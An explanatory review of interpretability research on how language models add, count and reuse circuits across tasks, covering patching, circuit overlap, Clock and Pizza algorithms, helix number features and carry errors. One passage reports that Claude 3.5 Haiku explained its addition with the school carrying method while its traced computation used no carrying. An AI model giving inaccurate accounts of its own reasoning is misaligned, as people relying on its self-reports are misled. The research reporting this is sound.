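# How language models do arithmetic, counting and search with circuits shared across tasks

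## What it means for a model to borrow a routine, and how this is shown

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train a general-purpose network on an enormous amount of text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The trained model can add, count and find a route through a set of links, although its developers did not program it to do so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how it does these things by examining the inside of a trained network and changing parts of it to see which ones produce a given answer.

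Researchers have repeatedly found that models use the same component for different tasks. For example, to work out which month comes five months after October, a model may use its machinery for ordinary base-ten addition. A *borrowed routine* is a mechanism that the model uses for one task but that also serves, and probably first formed for, another. A *dedicated mechanism* formed through training on the same task the model uses it for. "Borrowed" is a figure of speech, since nothing in the model decides to reuse anything. Training strengthens whatever already helps a little, and strengthening a mechanism that partly works on a new kind of text is plausibly easier than building a new one.

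Whether a routine is borrowed or dedicated would matter in practice if the two kinds failed in different cases, or if borrowing gave models abilities that nobody has yet elicited. Most of the evidence comes from small open models and older commercial ones. It concerns mechanisms and is a poor guide to how well the strongest systems of late 2026 calculate.

### The parts of a language model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or short runs of digits. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. One run from input to next token is a *forward pass*, and the model produces no intermediate text during it.

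Each position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare it to the table in a jury room where a new panel of jurors comes in every morning. Each panel reads some of the notes on the table, adds its own and leaves. The jury has to return one verdict, although no juror presides.

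Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a head's attention pattern is the share it takes from each of those positions. *MLP neurons* are grouped in large blocks, one per layer, and work on one position at a time. Each neuron fires on certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires.

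A *circuit* is the subset of these components and their connections that produces a given behaviour. Researchers hope that circuits are small. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for circuits that kept only 1 to 2% of those connections and still recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on the task.

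### Three senses of "only a learned procedure"

A model learns everything it does, and no engineer built an adder into it. Taken literally, then, calling its arithmetic "only a learned procedure" does not distinguish it from anything else the model does. People who play down the arithmetic this way may still have a real distinction in mind, and there are at least three they could mean.

People who say a model reuses a routine may mean that the machinery first developed for another task, so the routine is borrowed. They may mean that several tasks share the machinery, whatever it first developed for. Or they may mean that the procedure works only when the model writes out its intermediate steps as a *chain of thought*, as with some kinds of step-by-step search, and fails when the model must answer in a single forward pass.

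Two tasks can share a routine without either having borrowed it from the other. This would happen if a model learned a single adder from training text that always mixed sums in digits with the same sums in story problems. A procedure that a model has to write out could still be dedicated entirely to one task. Dependence on written steps also varies between models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. A finding that a procedure works only when written out therefore applies to one model on one task, and may not hold for later models.

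### Why sharing does not prove borrowing

If one task borrows a routine from another, the routine formed for the other task. Finding that both tasks use the same neurons doesn't show this, because the neurons could have formed for either task or for something else. Two kinds of evidence do bear on which it was.

The more obvious evidence of borrowing is the order in which things appear during training. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model at different stages of training, and researchers can look for a mechanism in each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked the attention heads that copy the right name to the end of a sentence. In models of several sizes, these heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as, or just before, the model became able to do the task. That timing is good evidence that the heads produce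 the ability, but it would be evidence of borrowing only if the heads were already doing some other job.

It is also hard to tell when a mechanism forms. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compared when heads acquire their typical attention pattern with when the model begins to depend on them. In one model, switching off a set of heads did damage before their pattern had formed. In another, heads showed the pattern without performing the function. A researcher who dates heads by their attention patterns could therefore get the order wrong. An ability may also be nearly complete before the model can perform the task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) took the last checkpoint at which a model still failed a task, such as repeating a sequence, and set the attention of a few heads by hand. The ability appeared at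 once, so the other parts it needed must already have been in place. This does not show that those parts formed for something else, since the same task could have been shaping them all along.

Finetuning, a later and shorter round of training on narrower material, shows most clearly which use of a routine came first, because the first round ends before finetuning begins. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in some finetuned models with the same neuron in the original, and concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

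For most abilities no such clean break exists, and the better evidence is a trace of the donor task in the new one. For example, a model that adds months in base ten is evidence that the method came from ordinary arithmetic, because there are twelve months in a year and a mechanism learned from months alone would have no reason to use base ten.

The idea of reuse comes from neuroscience, where researchers also ask which function borrows from which. Michael Anderson, a cognitive scientist, used the term *neural reuse* for the view that brain circuits commonly acquire new functions, in evolution or in a single life, without losing their original ones. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the narrower idea of *neuronal recycling*. Reading and written arithmetic are too recent for the brain to have evolved areas for them, so learners must take over areas of cortex that evolved for other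 things, and the original function limits what the new skill can look like. In this case, the evolved function came first. Reuse need not extend to every pair of functions, however. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reviews a study of patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do nested arithmetic. So if human arithmetic recycles older circuits, they are probably not those of the language network, although some other studies do find that language and arithmetic interact.

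### Patching, ablation and overlap in an invented example

Suppose a toy model can complete both "3 + 4 =" and "Ann is 3. In 4 years she will be". Six components matter. Heads A and B bring the two numbers to the last position in the sum task, and heads C and D do this in the age task. In both tasks, MLP block M adds the numbers and block O turns the result into a digit.

A researcher who does not know any of this could start with *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "3 + 5 =" and saves M's output, then runs it on "3 + 4 =" and replaces M's output with the saved one. If the answer changes from 7 to 8, M's output carries the sum. The researcher then inserts the same saved output while the model answers the question about Ann. If that answer also becomes 8, M's output means the same thing in both tasks. This is one of the most direct tests of sharing, because it checks what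 information passes through a component as well as where.

Patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a real model. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients, which measure how steeply the answer's score would change if each activation shifted slightly. A gradient can be near zero where it is measured even though a larger change to the activation would affect the score. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, five in practice.

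*Ablation* is a blunter test. If both tasks fail when M is switched off or held at its average output, this suggests that both need M. But removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of components. Ablation can also miss a part that a task normally uses. Queloz and Beckmann stress that several combinations of mechanisms may each suffice for a task, in which case the task can still succeed after that part is removed.

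The two remaining measures compare whole circuits. *Circuit overlap* is the number of components that two circuits have in common, divided by the number in either (the Jaccard index):

J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

The sum circuit is A, B, M and O, and the age circuit is C, D, M and O. They share two of their six components, so J is 0.33.

*Cross-task faithfulness* is how much of one task survives when only the other task's circuit is left working. Ask the toy model about Ann, but let only the sum circuit work normally. Everything outside it gets the activations from a corrupted question, "Ann is 3. In 5 years she will be". The score to watch is the logit of 7 minus the logit of 8. Say the intact model scores b = 6 on the proper question and b′ = −6 on the corrupted one, and call the score under the intervention m. Then

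F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

which is 1 if the sum circuit does the whole job and 0 if it contributes nothing. In the toy model F comes out at 0. Heads C and D are not in the sum circuit, so they deliver 3 and 5 to block M, which duly adds them to 8. The adder is the same in both tasks and the score is still zero, because faithfulness tests whether the entire route carries over, from the input to the answer. A low score is compatible with a common step in the middle of the route, and only the patch on M would have revealed it.

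### An early case: names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave an early demonstration of reuse in a real model, GPT-2 Medium. In the first task, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should supply "Matthew". The second task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour. The researchers worked backwards from the answer with *path patching*, a refinement of activation patching. Path patching isolates one component's effect on another by holding the rest of the network fixed.

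Both circuits begin by detecting a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy one of the candidates into the answer, but they use the repetition differently. In the names task, the repeated name is the one to avoid, so three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from Robert and a "negative mover" head lowers Robert's score. In the colours task, the repetition of "pencil" points towards the answer, through three heads that gather the content of the question. The other 25 of the 32 heads (78%) belong to both circuits.

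That percentage is the best-known result of the study, but the experiment that followed is probably better evidence. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, though it always named one of the three colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active during this task, but they spread their effect over all the colours and slightly hindered the model. Merullo and colleagues then set the attention of these heads and of the negative mover by hand, so that it fell only on the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to Robert. This shows that the later heads respond to inhibition in the same way whether the text is about people or coloured objects. It doesn't provide a practical way to improve the model, because the experimenters had to know the wrong answers in advance.

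The evidence is weaker on which task borrowed from which, because the experiments studied a finished model and can't show what the heads first formed to do. The heads that are active during the colour task and mildly harm it do look left over from another use.

### How overlap can mislead

Whether 78% is a lot depends on how much any two circuits have in common, which seems to be a good deal. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and exam-style knowledge questions, in five open models. Counting attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, they found that the circuits of two different tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.56, whether or not the tasks were related. Ablating another task's circuit cut accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under one attribution method and 5.4 under the other. In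 Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. These look more like general-purpose components than a common algorithm, since 14 were MLP blocks and one of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text.

An overlap figure also depends heavily on the method used to find the circuits. For the same task in the same model, the two attribution methods produced circuits with an overlap index of only 0.23, which is lower than the index for the circuits a single method produced for two different tasks.

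This does not fully discredit the 78% figure, because Merullo and colleagues traced paths only between attention heads, whereas MLP blocks make up most of the common core in Llama-3.2-3B. Attention heads can be more task-specific. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the heads that carry a representation of the task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a set of examples, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. Addition was the exception among the six tasks Li and Subramani studied. Removing the components found in the addition circuit but not in its paired circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

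A shared component may do a different job for each task. An MLP block holds thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use the same block but different neurons. When Li and Subramani used single neurons as the units, nearly all of the overlap between tasks disappeared, and ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Tasks can also share a step unrelated to the ability being studied. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic problems also had effects on problems in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may have contributed as much to producing that answer as to weighing the evidence.

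Low overlap can be just as misleading. Take two circuits of 100 connections each, with five in common. Their Jaccard index is 5/195, or about 0.03. If those five transmit the result of the addition, both tasks depend on them, but the index weights all connections equally. Kisako and colleagues think something like this happens in practice. They compared ten tasks, some linguistic and some arithmetical, in five open models. Most pairs of tasks had few connections in common, but cross-task faithfulness varied much more than overlap did, which would make sense if several tasks relied heavily on the same small set of connections. Conversely, Hanna and colleagues had earlier found circuits that contained most of the components of a known reference circuit but reproduced the model's behaviour less well than others with similar overlap.

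Faithfulness tests can mislead when a circuit is too large, because it will contain parts that belong to some other task. Kisako and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for spelling out an expression in words. When its size was fixed at 2.5% of all connections, it could also do a fair amount of calculating. They attributed this to surplus connections, because the effect weakened when they cut each circuit down to the smallest set of connections that still performed its own task.

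### Whether one neuron does several jobs

Single neurons are a finer unit than blocks, which hold thousands of them, but for years most researchers doubted that they were a good unit to study. Anthropic (2023) summed up the prevailing view that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into cleaner features. On that view, finding a neuron that served two tasks would be very weak evidence of a shared routine, since the neuron could be doing something different in each.

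Several results from 2026 go against this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from plain neurons need no more units than circuits built from autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the early examples of polysemantic neurons and now argues that the field misread them. The essay treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and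 on what counts as a single function.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more measured. It studied a different Qwen model and found that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some are polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier work had examined what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

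Many neurons may still serve more than one task. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the subject is a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. If two tasks depend on the same neuron, the new findings give fair reason to think that it does the same thing in both. Dependence on the same MLP block is only weak evidence of a shared function.

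Cammarata's account of how neurons grow offers some help in working out which use of a routine came first. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is borrowing on a very small scale, and the order is visible. We don't yet know how common such borrowing is.

Even when individual neurons are legible, a circuit can contain many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test on 23 open models of how many neurons each must keep per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. The neurons involved also vary between examples of the same task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a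 task's examples typically covered only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A researcher who traces a single sum neuron by neuron may therefore get a readable account that mostly does not apply to the next sum.

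## Addition in a network trained only to add, and in general language models

The clearest example of a dedicated mechanism comes from a network so small that researchers could work out nearly everything it does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, only on *modular addition*. The network therefore had no mechanism from another task to reuse. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where four hours after 11 is 3. The limit in the main experiment was 113, so 100 + 50 equalled 37.

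There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly while failing on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised them. It got almost all of the unseen sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

### The Clock algorithm

After the jump, the network adds by rotation, which later researchers named the *Clock* algorithm. It places the first number, a, on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 360k/113 degrees. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network represents the angle by two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the second number, b.

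Adding the coordinates of two points does not add their angles. That takes products, and school trigonometry supplies the right ones:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and MLP neurons compute these two values. The output weights then give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

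For the correct answer, the angle on the left is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score reaches its maximum of 1.

On a twelve-hour clock, 11 + 4 is 3. Each hour is 30°, so 11 is at 330°, with coordinates (0.87, −0.5), and 4 is at 120°, with coordinates (−0.5, 0.87). The first identity gives 0.87 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.87 = 0. The second gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 after rounding. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3, so 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87.

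That margin is narrow, and with 113 positions on the circle the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The trained network widens the margin by using five circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but it scores −0.99 on the circle with k = 35. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

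Nanda and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of one of these frequencies. Replacing the outputs of all 433 with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores clearly hurt its performance, while removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the network's error by 70%.

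Because they knew the finished mechanism, they could also look for it earlier in training. At each stage they deleted the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. The network was memorising until about pass 1,400. The rotation mechanism then grew until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as *weight decay*, a pressure during training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

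*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely. It also notes that such measures usually come from analyzing the finished mechanism. This limits their use for finding out when a borrowed routine formed, because a researcher who has not yet identified the adder in a general language model has nothing to track.

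### A rival algorithm for the same task

Training on one task does not always produce the same mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on modular addition with a limit of 59. The numbers again formed circles, but some networks used a different procedure, which the researchers named *Pizza*. It begins with the midpoint between the two numbers' positions:

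midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to detect which line. Detecting it requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

The Pizza score for an answer c is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, this factor is 0.97 for 2 + 1 but only 0.26 for 11 + 4, although both sums equal 3. It is zero for 11 + 5, because 11 and 5 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are also at the centre, so the network can't use that circle to tell these sums apart.

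When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%; with three circles it was 91.4%. The errors depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the Pizza formula predicts. At least in this simple setting, knowing the mechanism makes it possible to predict which sums a network is likely to get wrong. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could use attention, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

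A small network trained only to add can use one mechanism for several kinds of input. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a transformer that does modular addition both on plain numbers and on variables that stand for numbers. The transformer's activity just before the last MLP block was similar whenever the underlying sum was the same. This suggests that it uses a single adder for both kinds of input, though there is no sign that it learned the adder for one kind and then reused it for the other.

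### Numbers on a helix

General language models are trained on text where numbers appear in prices, dates and page references, and ordinary sums do not wrap round at 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, nevertheless argue that these models use a form of the Clock. They tested three open models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

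In the residual stream, each number's representation had one part that grew linearly with the number and others that repeated with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each repeating part traces a circle, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix. The researchers therefore describe a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, plus cos(360°*a*/*T*) and sin(360°*a*/*T*) for each of the four periods *T*.

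Circles of different periods give different information about a sum such as 36 + 59. On the circle of period 10, numbers that end in 6 lie at 216° and numbers that end in 9 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 180°, the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle of period 100, 36 lies at 129.6° and 59 at 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Consecutive numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 93 or 97. They are 36° apart on the circle of period 10, which can therefore determine the last digit much more reliably.

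To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activation that the helix formula gives for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's real activation. Using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial in the first number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect.

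They then traced the sum through GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer. With 1% of the neurons active and the rest held at their average, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with periodic formulas preserved about three quarters of that performance.

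There is good evidence for the helix, but the evidence for the rotation is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks combine the two helices through the identities above, but they could not isolate this step. The helix of the sum also has a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. On some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine-direction summary, so it probably leaves out something the model uses there.

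Periodic number features in a model don't show whether its addition circuit came from another task. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports these features in many language models, but they can also emerge in models trained only on addition. In those models, the outcome depended on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the answer spans several tokens, each token is a sum modulo 1000, so the network has to solve a modular problem. If the answer is one token, several strategies work, and the result varied with the training procedure. The paper also notes that building periodic features into a model's number embeddings helps it learn arithmetic.

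### Neurons that each apply part of a rule

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) classified individual neurons and reached a different description. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which they describe in the most detail. Using activation patching, they identified a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. In the middle and late layers, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

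Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another kind of neuron fires whenever the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest, though none determines the answer alone. The researchers call this a *bag of heuristics* and place it between a proper algorithm and memorised answers. They could classify 91% of the important neurons in this way, but they had chosen the categories by looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped sufficiently with the expected pattern.

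Two knockout experiments support the account. In the first, researchers switched off all neurons of one type, such as those for an even first number. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they worked out which rules should apply to a particular problem and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. A researcher can therefore use the numbers in a sum to identify neurons important for solving it before running the model.

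Predicting which sums the model would get wrong proved harder. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that slightly more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong, although they had expected too few rules to apply to those problems. The matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than on the problems the model got right. This explains a failure after the fact but doesn't give a simple description of which sums are at risk, whereas the Pizza algorithm has one.

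They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training checkpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, the neurons that still applied the same rules at the end of training made, on average, 79% of the contribution of all rule-applying neurons. They found no sign that these neurons had displaced an older arithmetic method. But the analysis starts at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so it can't show whether the neurons had an earlier use. The experiments used sums written in digits, and the same sums in words or code might use other neurons.

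### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP neurons, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt they studied, they graphed which features influenced which others, then tested the main links by changing features in the original model. The graphs gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published cases are successes and not a random sample.

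For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum's rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

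The model never carries a 1 in this graph. The rough path determines the tens, and it only has to be accurate to within about 5, because the last digit identifies the exact sum within that range. The combined feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition tables that children memorise.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, however, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the answer in this longer prompt too and found the same features as before, with no carrying. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process, which need not produce the same method. The model's explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, but it is not evidence of how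 the model adds them.

### Digit sums in text that is not arithmetic

The feature for 6 and 9 also fires in text that isn't written as a sum. In one table of astronomical observations, a measurement starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, the figure after $26,880 is $35,820, which is roughly $9,000 more.

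A surprising example is predicting the publication year in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume was published in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. In the graph for this prediction, five features that also appear in ordinary sums combine with others that represent when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

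The swap is strong evidence of sharing in the citation case, but for the tables the only evidence is examples of the feature firing. The evidence for borrowing is more indirect. A mechanism that had formed for citations alone could associate particular volumes of a journal with particular years, and would have no obvious need for a general table of last digits. But the feature could have formed on explicit sums, on tables or on both, and Lindsey and colleagues did not follow it through training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a related case in Llama, an open model, which uses base-ten addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

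A shared adder is only useful if the model can control what happens to the result. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the next token, but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Features that represent the type of expression favour the intermediate step over the direct answer. It remains unclear how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

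### Whether the accounts are compatible

The helix and the partial rules conflict less than they seem to. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, and the partial rules describe when its neurons fire. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 in the sum, and the neuron fires when the wave is high. It will then fire for sums that end in certain neighbouring digits, which is the kind of pattern Nikankin and colleagues count as a rule. They accept that models use periodic features and object only to treating these as the whole mechanism.

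Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths are consistent with this account. Its rough path does what the straight line and the circle of period 100 could do, and its last-digit path does what the shorter periods do. However, Anthropic's researchers also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, and smooth waves describe those features poorly. In all three studies, general models add by combining several partial estimates. The small network with its five circles does something similar, though all of its estimates follow one formula.

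The accounts disagree about how a model turns two digits into one. Rotation handles every pair of digits with the same operation, while a lookup table needs an entry for each pair, and training could leave a single entry weak or missing. If a model uses rotation, there should be no component whose removal spoils only sums of 6 and 9. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, exchanging one entry for another changed the answer as expected if the model uses a table. The evidence therefore favours a table in that model, but the question remains open for GPT-J, where nobody has isolated the step at which a rotation would have to happen. Different models may well have learned different methods.

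### Errors in carrying

All these experiments used numbers short enough for the model to write the answer as a single token, or nearly so. Some models write every digit as a separate token, which makes carrying harder because they have to produce the leftmost digit first, although carries come from the right.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that such models look ahead by only one digit. The first digit of 147 + 293 depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 13, or to 14 with a carry from the units, so they produce a carry either way and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do, so a model that ignores the units can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

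In general, let t be the sum of the digits in the next column and m the largest carry that could enter it. Under the rule, the carry is either t/10 or (t + m)/10, both rounded down, with a random choice between them if they differ. With four numbers, m is 3. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the rule gives a carry of 2 or 3 and a first digit of 8 or 9. The correct answer is 901.

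The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write one digit per token. While the models were writing the first digit of a three-digit answer, a simple classifier could recover the last digit from their activations less than 24% of the time, suggesting they had hardly computed it. When one digit of lookahead was enough for a sum of two numbers, both models got the first digit right 99 to 100% of the time. When the tens digits added to 9, this fell to between 71% and 86%.

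So the errors are where the rule predicts, but there are fewer of them than guessing would produce. This is partly obscured in Baeumel and colleagues' overall figures. They predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit for two numbers, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common, when 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs. With random digits and up to ten numbers, the rule instead predicts an accuracy of 1 − (n − 1)/20 for n numbers, which is 95% for two, 85% for four and 55% for ten. Gemma's accuracy on two numbers is higher than this, so it probably gets some information from the units.

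With more numbers to add, accuracy on the first digit followed the predicted decline fairly closely if the prompt included one solved example. Without an example, the models did worse than the rule predicted, and carrying is only part of the reason. Gemma got the whole answer right for 96.5% of sums of two numbers but 37.6% of sums of four. With four numbers, it got the units digit right only 58% of the time, although no carry can affect that digit.

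Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits as one token, did not have this trouble with three-digit sums, but it did when an answer was split between two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, a carry starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds into the thousands. Llama-3-8B often got the thousands digit wrong in such cases because it had to write that digit before the last three. It did well when the carry started in the hundreds column.

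A newer account replaces the strict limit with a noisy estimate. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and in effect rounds it down to get the carry. A column's carry potential is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds column of 147 + 293 this gives 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, which still rounds down to 1 if the estimate is slightly off. For 147 + 255 it gives 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a slight underestimate could round down to 0 and the model would miss the carry.

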